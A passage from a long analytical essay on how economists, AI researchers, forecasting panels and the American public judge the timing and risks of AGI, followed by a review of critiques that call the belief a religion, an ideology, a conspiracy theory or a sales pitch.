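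By a standard formula, the interest rate after inflation is roughly *r* = *ρ* + *θg*, where *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *ρ* is how much people prefer having things sooner, and *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. When Chow and colleagues were writing, the American government could borrow for thirty years at less than 2% above inflation. They concluded that markets were not expecting AI to cause explosive growth or extinction within those thirty years.

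The argument is appealing because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are wrong. But few investors may have thought about AGI, and those who expect it can't easily correct the price. They would have to bet against government bonds for years, perhaps with borrowed money, before other investors agreed. A bet on extinction would make money only if prices moved before everyone died. The formula also detects fast growth rather than AGI itself. If the economists are right that even rapid AI progress would raise growth only from 2.5% to 3.5%, the interest rate would rise by about one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or inflation policy.

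In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect on bond yields by studying how they moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall, whereas they would have risen if each release had made investors expect explosive growth. There were few releases, and much has happened since. Still, bond prices from those years give no sign that investors as a whole shared the AI companies' expectations.

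### Why the answers move so much

Some of the variation comes from wording alone. In the 2023 survey of conference authors, AI Impacts gave half the respondents a set of years and asked how likely HLMI was by each. It gave the others a set of probabilities and asked for the years. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, in 2057, and the second put it 17 years away, in 2040. The groups were random, so their views should have been the same on average. Yet even 34 years was less than the combined figure of 37 from the previous year's survey, which suggests that researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner.

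Wording has a much larger effect on small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so wording may sway them less, but a 5% estimate from a survey still shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

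A question can also be hard to understand. The first LEAP report, published in 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. But the institute had actually asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that rapid progress best matched what had happened. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the mistake.

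The difference can be large. Suppose a panellist thinks that 90% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if it isn't. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should expect about 36% of the panel to choose it (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). If she instead predicts that 23% of the panel will choose it, she must think rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

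Few people probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some panellists probably gave their own probability and others estimated a share of the panel, so nobody can tell what the 23% means. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

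The institute asked in this way because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and see who predicted them best. It also said that its main findings rested on many other questions. titotal accepted both points and suggested asking for people's own probabilities as well as a prediction that can be scored. Panellists do give a probability in the 2026 question about AGI, but the question still depends on what the panel will agree on. A panellist who expects AGI by 2040, followed by a long argument about whether it counts, would give a later date than her own view of the technology implies.

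Profession explains less of the difference between forecasts than one might expect. When the institute compared its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce. The heads of AI companies differ more from the panel. *Introducing LEAP* contrasts the panel with Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years at the time. In October 2026 he estimated two to three years, which is substantially sooner even after allowing for the time that had passed. Company heads see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also need investors to share their expectations.

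Survey results depend on who replies as well as who is invited. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, seventeen years earlier than the date conference authors gave for a 50% chance of it. With some simplification, Epoch describes the respondents as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

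The conference authors are a better sample, but 85% of those invited didn't take part. AI Impacts looked for signs that this had distorted the results and found no large effect. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as the average author to respond, but their views on the risk of extremely bad outcomes were much like everyone else's. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Enthusiasts therefore can't have dominated the survey, but most of these experts were giving dates for something they had thought little about.

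## What the public believes

Most of the conference authors had thought little about when AGI would arrive, and members of the public have probably thought about it even less, but pollsters still asked Americans about AI repeatedly in 2026. The answers reflect several distinct opinions, though headlines tend to present them as one. A person can expect superintelligence and welcome it, or fear AI without expecting AGI. Someone may want AI slowed down because of a nearby data centre, and a convinced singularitarian may still vote based on food prices.

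### When people expect it

Few pollsters ask the public when advanced AI will arrive. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has asked about sentient AI in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023 the median forecast was that it would arrive within five years, and one in five Americans thought some AI systems were already sentient. These answers suggest that many people don't think of advanced AI as distant, but they aren't forecasts of AGI, because sentience means a capacity for feelings, which a machine could have without being able to do an engineer's job.

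In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer from members of the public was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

The institute also asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The public's median answer was three hours, close to the experts' 3.4. Anthropic's Mythos model passed three hours before the survey closed. The public's two answers imply that going from three hours to eight would take about eleven years, or one doubling every seven or eight years. On the trend that *AI 2027* extended, task lengths had been doubling about every four months. The experts' answers imply a doubling only about every three years, so they expected a sharp slowdown too. The medians for the two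 questions may come from different people, but it seems unlikely that many respondents were extrapolating from a trend. Most may simply have meant 2037 as a date a long way off.

The panel's public members also rated AI's future importance lower than the experts did. On a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8, their average rating for AI in 2040 was 7.25, compared with about 8 for the experts. The public average had barely changed from 7.18 nine months earlier.

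Many people think AI already matches or surpasses them in some respects. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 21% of adults under 45 said AI was better than humans at reasoning and thinking, and another 27% said it was about the same. Among older adults, the figures were 14% and 17%. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,505 adults that May, in which 56% of chatbot users said AI models were smarter than they were, up from 49% in early 2025. Someone with this view might think AGI already exists, yet still doubt that an AI will be able to do a day's programming unsupervised before 2037.

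People can expect AI to take jobs without expecting AGI. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Such trucks could eliminate his job even if their software could do nothing but drive.

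Rainie and Anderson also found that 45% of adults expected AI to influence their daily routine heavily within five years, and another 18% said it already did. Only 16% thought AI would never affect them much. Most Americans therefore expect AI to be important in their own lives fairly soon. No good poll shows what share expect AGI or superintelligence within ten years, so nobody can say whether most Americans agree with the singularitarian timetable.

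### How many people fear extinction

Polls on whether AI might wipe out humanity give very different figures. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults that same month, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). But when the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

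Some of the difference may come from events in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger and Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The wording probably matters more. Someone who puts the risk at 2% can truthfully say they are "somewhat concerned" about what "could potentially" happen, and "moderate" doesn't correspond to any number. "Likely" usually means more than 50%. The results suggest that about a quarter of American voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction and that a much larger group thought the possibility worth worrying about. That quarter put the risk far higher than the typical AI researcher, whose estimate in 2023 was 5%.

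Singularitarians who fear AI mostly fear a machine with its own aims. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that most Americans also worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac University made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it.

The September warnings don't seem to have changed what people think of AI in ordinary life. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University, 2025). The figure had risen to 55% by March 2026, well before Amodei's essay, as Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported, and it was 53% in late September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) described an Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults,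 finished on 20 September, in which 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society. That was the highest figure since Ipsos began asking the question in March, but the increase from 36% in August is no larger than the poll's margin of error.

The main change came even earlier in a longer series of surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned.

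| When Pew asked | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Almost all the change in public opinion happened in the eight months after ChatGPT came out, and most of it came from people who already had mixed feelings. The totals stayed the same over the next three years, despite new models, open letters and scenarios with specific dates.

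More specific worries, which people can hold without taking superintelligence seriously, have kept growing. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, and *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported sharp rises in the shares who expected AI to harm the environment and schools over the next twenty years. Young adults drove both increases.

A HarrisX poll that found most voters favourable to AI looks like an outlier. HarrisX interviewed 2,011 registered voters in July 2026 and found that 56% viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably (Barrab, 2026). In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters a few months earlier, only 26% had a favourable view and 46% a negative one (The Washington Times, 2026). More than a quarter of NBC's respondents took neither side, compared with less than a tenth of HarrisX's, so NBC may have made it easier to give a neutral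 answer. That could explain why fewer of its respondents were favourable, but it doesn't easily explain why unfavourable views outnumbered favourable ones in the NBC poll and not in the HarrisX poll.

### Experts are more hopeful

In Pew surveys from the second half of 2024, published in April 2025, 56% of 1,013 AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap on LEAP in 2026 was much smaller, at 57.5% of experts against 42% of the public. Pew's public figure may be lower partly because respondents could answer that the good and the bad would be about equal. People who volunteer for a forecasting panel such as LEAP may also be unusually comfortable with technology.

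On LEAP, the public expected slower progress and worse outcomes than the experts did. This combination is rare in the organised camps, where both optimists and pessimists tend to expect AGI soon. Much of the public seems to dislike where AI is going, even at the modest pace they expect. Similar shares of the LEAP public and experts, about two thirds of each, thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

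### "Too fast", "slow down" and "stop"

Most Americans say that AI is developing too quickly, and they were saying so before the companies did. In February 2026, Pew found that 63% held this view, while 19% were content with the pace, 2% wanted it faster and 16% were unsure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71% (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with about a quarter satisfied (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). These pollsters used different questions and samples, so the three figures don't show that concern rose and then fell. Pew's October survey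 did find more people worried about the pace than before.

The share of people who want AI development to stop depends heavily on what other answers a survey offers. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. In Politico's poll, 48% thought AI was now advanced enough that people should pause its development outright, while others preferred to keep building for the sake of the benefits. When Quinnipiac University offered four answers, only 30% chose to stop development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow it. The CBS poll likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

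Much of the apparent support for a halt therefore seems to come from people who would accept a slowdown. That puts the public closer to Amodei's position than to PauseAI's, although 30% is still substantial support for a halt, given that about 60 people protested for one at Google DeepMind.

Most Americans also favor safety in the argument about competition that has run from Vinge to Vance. In the Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to keep its lead over other countries, and 23% put the lead first. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll split 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 on a similar choice. Neither question required respondents to suppose that China would get there first, so the results don't show whether they would still choose safety if it meant giving up the lead.

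People who want AI slowed also have very different concerns. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to write assignments, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. She wanted rules to protect children, teenagers and privacy, and her reasons would be just as good if AI never improved again.

### Party, age and country

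In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is moving too fast. The parties differ less on whether AI could kill everyone. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that it would, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of it. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a priority. They disagreed more about the environment and competing with China.

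The partisan pattern is also recent. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while overall confidence had barely changed. The president was a Democrat at the first date and a Republican at the second, so some respondents may have been judging the government in charge of AI more than the technology. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

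Adults under 30 are more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60, and Gallup found that the share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. But young adults are also more impressed by what AI can do, and they build more with it. Among chatbot users aged 18 to 29, 36% told Rainie and Anderson's team that they had made their own AI agent, compared with 20% of all users. The Rutgers survey found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it. So unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for the fear, and a campaign to get more people to try chatbots probably wouldn't reduce it.

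Americans are among the people most worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans and a median of 34% across all the countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos questioned people online, and its Chinese respondents were richer and more urban than the country as a whole, so the true gap is probably smaller. Both surveys asked about AI in everyday life. No good study compares when people in different countries expect AGI, and conclusions about "the public" in this debate are mostly about Americans.

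### Whether anyone votes on it

The British writer Robbins argues in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (2026) that fear of extinction is an elite concern. He compares it with England in 1009, when King Æthelred answered a Viking invasion with three days of national prayer. Robbins writes that lords and bishops dwelt on the end of the world while ordinary people had to deal with whichever warlord had just reached their village. For him, the modern equivalents of those lords and bishops are the members of both houses of Parliament and the bishop who warned the prime minister that AI could kill everyone within a decade. They wrote under the banner of ControlAI, a group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence.

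Robbins had noticed friends starting to talk this way and looked for the same feeling in the wider public, but didn't find it. He argues that people voice alarm when surveyed about the dangers of AI, but the subject had not featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, which records the national problems that Britons name without prompting.

In *The Argument*'s survey of American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, only about 2% did both. The other 4% or so who ranked AI as a top issue didn't consider extinction likely, and may have had other concerns, such as jobs.

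But the same numbers are evidence against calling the belief an elite one. An unprompted list of issues would have missed nearly everyone in that survey who thought extinction likely, because they would have named something else. AI's absence from the Issues Index is good evidence that Britons don't treat it as a pressing problem, but poor evidence of what they would say if asked whether AI might kill them.

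It is harder to explain why people who expect the end of humanity care more about other things. Some may tell a pollster it is "likely" only to express their dislike of AI. Others may expect extinction in, say, 200 years, in which case it is reasonable to worry about the rent first. Many feel powerless. Theusch, the truck driver, brought up the *Terminator* films and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking the same people for a probability, a date and a ranking of issues, and such a poll would be cheap to run.

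Jain, who directs political data at *The Argument*, expects priorities to change quickly if the danger starts to feel real. He compares AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. There is a hint of this in his survey, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. By late September, 69% of Americans told Ipsos they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. Still, AI seems to have decided few votes in November's midterm elections, and Robbins said the public had not caught the mood "at least yet".

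### What people think of the forecasters

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 45% had no trust at all, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. Ipsos found that 73% thought the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

People are less cynical about the companies' aims than these figures suggest. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies were trying to use AI to give themselves more power, and the same share said to replace human workers, but 71% said to make scientific and medical advances. Since 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% of respondents must have believed the companies were seeking both power and scientific advances. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% of adults expected technology companies to be extremely or very effective in helping people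 adapt to AI, slightly more than said this about universities, though people who expect this may still distrust the companies' motives.

Most people don't dismiss AI executives' warnings, even though they distrust the executives. Only 26% of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. Similarly, people who don't trust tobacco executives would still believe one who said that cigarettes kill. But when the Future of Life Institute's survey asked who should make decisions about superhuman AI, the companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies. Quinnipiac University found that 86% wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

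Public opinion of politicians on AI is little better. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. On the parties, 39% said they trusted neither with it, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

All these questions are about company leaders, companies and politicians, whom most people have at least heard of. No good study has measured how the public sees AI safety researchers, rationalists, effective altruists or singularitarians, or how many people know these groups exist. The polls on trust also don't distinguish between Amodei, who sells AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company.

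## The charge that it is a religion, an ideology or a sales pitch

Most Americans don't dismiss AI leaders' warnings of extinction as marketing, but some academics and journalists who study those leaders are more suspicious. They argue that people expect AGI because of religious longing, an ideology with roots in eugenics, the kind of thinking that sustains conspiracy theories, or financial interest.

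These charges are about why people hold a belief, and a belief with a bad cause can still be true, just as a hypochondriac can fall ill. The cause matters if people would have believed the same thing whatever the evidence, because then their belief gives others no reason to think it is true.

### Religion

The religious comparison is older than DeepMind or OpenAI. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular science books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that both groups of writers feel alienated from the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to live there in purified bodies. Kurzweil and Moravec complain about biology, which makes people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Their new world belongs to intelligent machines, and the purified body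 is a computer running a copy of someone's mind. Geraci and Robinson trace this structure to texts including Revelation and 1 Corinthians, in which Paul promises that the dead will rise in bodies that cannot decay.

The Social Science Research Council points out that in many stories about AI, as in many apocalyptic texts, upheaval has to come before paradise. The philosopher Émile Torres told Religion News Service (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026) that the singularity resembles the Rapture and that freezing the dead offers a kind of resurrection. Torres grew up evangelical, later became a transhumanist, and has since left transhumanism, which they say had filled "a religion-shaped hole".

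The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that looks even more like theology. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future superintelligence that would punish people who had known it might exist but had not helped to create it. Singler compared the idea with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for years, which made it famous.

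But religious language about AI is common among people who have no view about the singularity. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, examined people who said online that an algorithm had blessed them, for example because a post had spread widely or, in one case, because a traveller had an empty row on a long flight. Journalists use such language too, as when AP (2025) likened Geoffrey Hinton to a "modern-day prophet" for warning about AI. Counting religious words is therefore a poor way to measure how religious believers in the singularity are. Singler describes religion and AI as "entangled", meaning that they cannot be neatly separated. This is a weaker claim than saying that one is a form of the other.

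Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015 to develop and worship a "Godhead" based on AI. He closed it in 2020, gave its funds of about $175,000 to a civil rights charity, and announced a revival in 2023. The church had little influence on the AI companies or on the older singularitarian groups. If people expected AGI mainly out of religious need, a church that openly served that need should have done better.

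In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci considers whether the parallels with religion count against the forecast. No apocalyptic vision has yet come true, so perhaps nobody should believe the latest one. He also gives the reply that Kurzweil and Moravec point to machines people have built. The argument from past failures depends on which past cases someone compares with AGI. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before the Wright brothers, and those stories were no guide to whether an aeroplane would work. A prophecy that everyone will die also can't have a good track record, because nobody would be alive after it came true.

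A wish for immortality might still bias people toward predicting AGI just in time to save themselves, with a 30-year-old expecting it within fifty years and a 60-year-old within about twenty. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a collection of past AI predictions and did not find it.

Geraci's parallels also fit some believers much better than others. They suit Kurzweil, who hopes to live forever, better than David Chalmers, who thought human-level AI unlikely before 2040 and argued from premises that a critic could reject one at a time. The experts on the LEAP panel who gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 did not obviously hope for anything like Kurzweil's immortality. Some scholars of religion also dispute the likeness. Geraci and Robinson report that Noreen Herzfeld found the promises of life as a machine at odds with most of what Christianity means by transcendence.

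The comparison is most useful where people seem to rely on hope because evidence is missing. A trend in computing power might support a date for AGI, but it isn't evidence that a copy of someone's mind would be that person, or that a superintelligence would choose to cure ageing.

### Groups that turned controlling

Marc Andreessen used the comparison as an accusation in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who faces 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. According to Religion News Service, the man had called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Andreessen wrote that the preachers of an "apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. Yudkowsky and most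 other advocates of AI safety condemned the attack. Prosecutors have accused only one man, so the case is poor evidence of a cult.

The evidence is better for a few small groups on the edge of the rationalist community. Leverage Research, which the philosopher Geoff Anders started in 2011, planned to improve the world by first working out a theory of the human mind. Staff practised on one another in long sessions about their beliefs and emotions, and many lived together. The original organisation broke up in 2019. In 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, wrote that the work had done her lasting psychological harm, and that some colleagues had come to fear that people could plant something like demons in each other's minds. Other former members remembered the place more fondly.

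The group that journalists call the Zizians, after its leader's online name, was far more dangerous. Its members met through rationalist circles in the San Francisco area but fell out with the main organisations, and in 2019 several of them blockaded an event for alumni of the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops. They combined strict veganism with a theory that the two halves of the brain can be separate selves, one good and one evil. Rationalists warned each other about the group for years. Six people died between 2022 and 2025 in violence that investigators have linked to it: a landlord, a couple in Pennsylvania, a border patrol agent and two of the group's own associates.

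In 2025 the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan interviewed former members of several such groups for the magazine *Asterisk* and tried to explain why the community produces them. Brennan thought that Yudkowsky's essays attract people who hope to learn to think better, and that some of them feel let down and look for a teacher who promises more. Those who believe the fate of the world depends on a handful of people will also put up with treatment they would refuse in an ordinary job. The worst groups lived and worked together, lost touch with outsiders, and spent their days analysing each other's minds instead of doing work that could visibly fail.

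The expectation of AGI contributes to this by raising the stakes. It can't be the main cause, because thousands of people who share it have ordinary jobs and family lives. Leverage Research was mainly about psychology, and the Zizians regarded the leading AI safety organisations as enemies. Still, a person who thinks the world may end in five years has less reason to keep up the friendships and savings that make it easy to leave a bad group, and leaders have taken advantage of that. Social life can become strange too. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties at which half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct.

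### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had helped write a rebuttal to the 2023 pause letter, make a historical argument about the origins of the pursuit of AGI. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to people merging with technology and spreading through space, and longtermists think improving the far future is a key moral priority.

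In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym began as a way to save space. When they mentioned Nick Bostrom in a draft, they had to add that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, knew the leading cosmist Ben Goertzel well, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped found longtermism. Torres needed nearly as long a list for other people.

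In their 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also argue that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building it, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

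The lineage begins with Julian Huxley, a biologist and prominent eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, eugenicists tried to change a population over generations by influencing who had children. The second began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of altering people directly, and later enthusiasts added nanotechnology and AI. Transhumanists asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human when technology might create something better. Their ideas passed through the Extropian mailing list to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and from them to AI companies. Religion News Service quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

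Other evidence concerns attitudes to race and intelligence. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropian list in which he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. *Superintelligence* discusses embryo selection as one way to produce cleverer people. Torres says several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence.

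If all of this is correct, it matters for what people want from AGI and whom they might neglect, but it has little bearing on when AGI will arrive. The measurements behind the scaling hypothesis don't depend on anything Huxley believed. Similarly, Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were all eugenicists, and researchers still use their methods to test medicines.

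Much of the published criticism is about the grouping. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that people as opposed as Andreessen and Yudkowsky share assumptions that outsiders would find odd, such as that the future will become very strange very soon. Similarly, a medieval peasant would first notice that both American parties believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become a machine. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Gebru and Torres do allow for some of this. Globaia, in a simplified guide to their paper, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the ideologies.

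Brennan later told Religion News Service that Andreessen did not belong in the group even for his views on AI, because he expects it to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone or take apart the asteroid belt to house immortals. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, called the thesis highly polemical and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that what counts as polemical depends on the reader, and that people had good reason to be upset about a powerful movement with racist ideas.

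Some of the dispute is about what counts as extinction. Torres believes that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate our species, because whatever came next would not be human. Brennan calls Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met, and objects to Torres deciding for everyone else that an uploaded mind with their memories would not be them. Someone who thinks people could survive as software will see a rescue in what Torres considers an extermination, and no fact about AI will settle that disagreement.

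Gebru's own objection to effective altruism goes back to a conversation more than ten years before the acronym was coined, when someone told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else because so many people might live in the future. If AI safety rested on that calculation, its supporters would not need to believe that AGI was likely. But Brennan points out that hardly anyone reorganises their life around a one-in-a-billion risk. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 typically gave AGI an even chance by 2033. Most of them seem to disagree with Gebru more about how likely AGI is than about whether a minuscule risk can outweigh everything else.

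The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that AGI is near, but their shared history does make their agreement weaker evidence. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor at a Singularity Summit, Altman credits Yudkowsky, and many of Anthropic's founders and early backers had ties to effective altruism. People who learned an idea from the same few writers will tend to repeat the same mistakes, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among strangers. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about eugenics, and neither does Gebru and Torres's main recommendation, that researchers build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, instead of one system meant to do everything.

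### Conspiracy theory

The sociologist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh have called the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory. In October 2025 Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, called belief in AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time.

A conspiracy theory usually alleges a secret plot, but belief in AGI doesn't need one because the companies announce their plans. Heaven's comparison is mainly about how the belief survives. AGI has no agreed definition, so believers can count almost any new product as progress towards it, and when a predicted date passes, they choose another. They also tend to think they see something most people miss, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did when he wrote that a few hundred people had "situational awareness".

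Conspiracy theorists also find patterns that mean nothing, and AI researchers can do the same. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they could read rough geographical coordinates from a language model's internal activity when it processed place names. Many people on social media took this as a sign that the model understood the world. In *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) got a recognisable map out of an untrained network with random connections. They fed it blurred coordinates mixed with irrelevant data, then used a simple statistical method to recover where the places were. The two results aren't equivalent, because their network received coordinates while the language model received only names. But their experiment shows that finding a map inside a network is not enough to conclude that the network understands geography.

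Some singularitarian claims fit Heaven's description well. In the Singularitarian FAQ, Worley was ready to blame a catastrophe if the singularity failed to arrive by 2030. The claim that "AGI is coming sooner than people think" is nearly as hard to refute.

Other forecasts are easy to test. Vinge, Jack Clark and Shane Legg all gave deadlines, and Legg's is the end of 2027. A vague definition also matters less when the forecaster has published a threshold, as Legg has.

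Changing a date isn't suspicious in itself, since weather forecasters revise their predictions every day. People protecting a belief from failure would only ever postpone the date, but the surveyed conference authors moved theirs earlier after ChatGPT came out, and the *AI 2027* team postponed its main forecast before the original date had passed.

A group that keeps moving its forecast still builds up a track record. Suppose a group says every ten years that there is an even chance of AGI within the next ten. If it is right about the odds each time, the chance of three decades passing without AGI is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, and the chance of five is one in 32. One miss proves little, but a run of five gives outsiders good reason to doubt the group's odds.

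Heaven's comparison therefore applies to people who won't say what would change their minds, but not to the expectation of near-term AGI as a whole. Conspiracy theories last because nothing can disprove them, whereas a forecast for next December can turn out to be wrong.

### How promises attract money

Sociologists of expectations study how claims about a future technology affect what people do now. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises their central idea, which is that an engineer's promise of a technology attracts investment and talented people and makes the subject respectable, all of which make the promise more likely to come true. Moore's law is a standard example. Chip companies used the doubling it predicted as a target and planned their spending to meet it, which helped to keep the doubling going.

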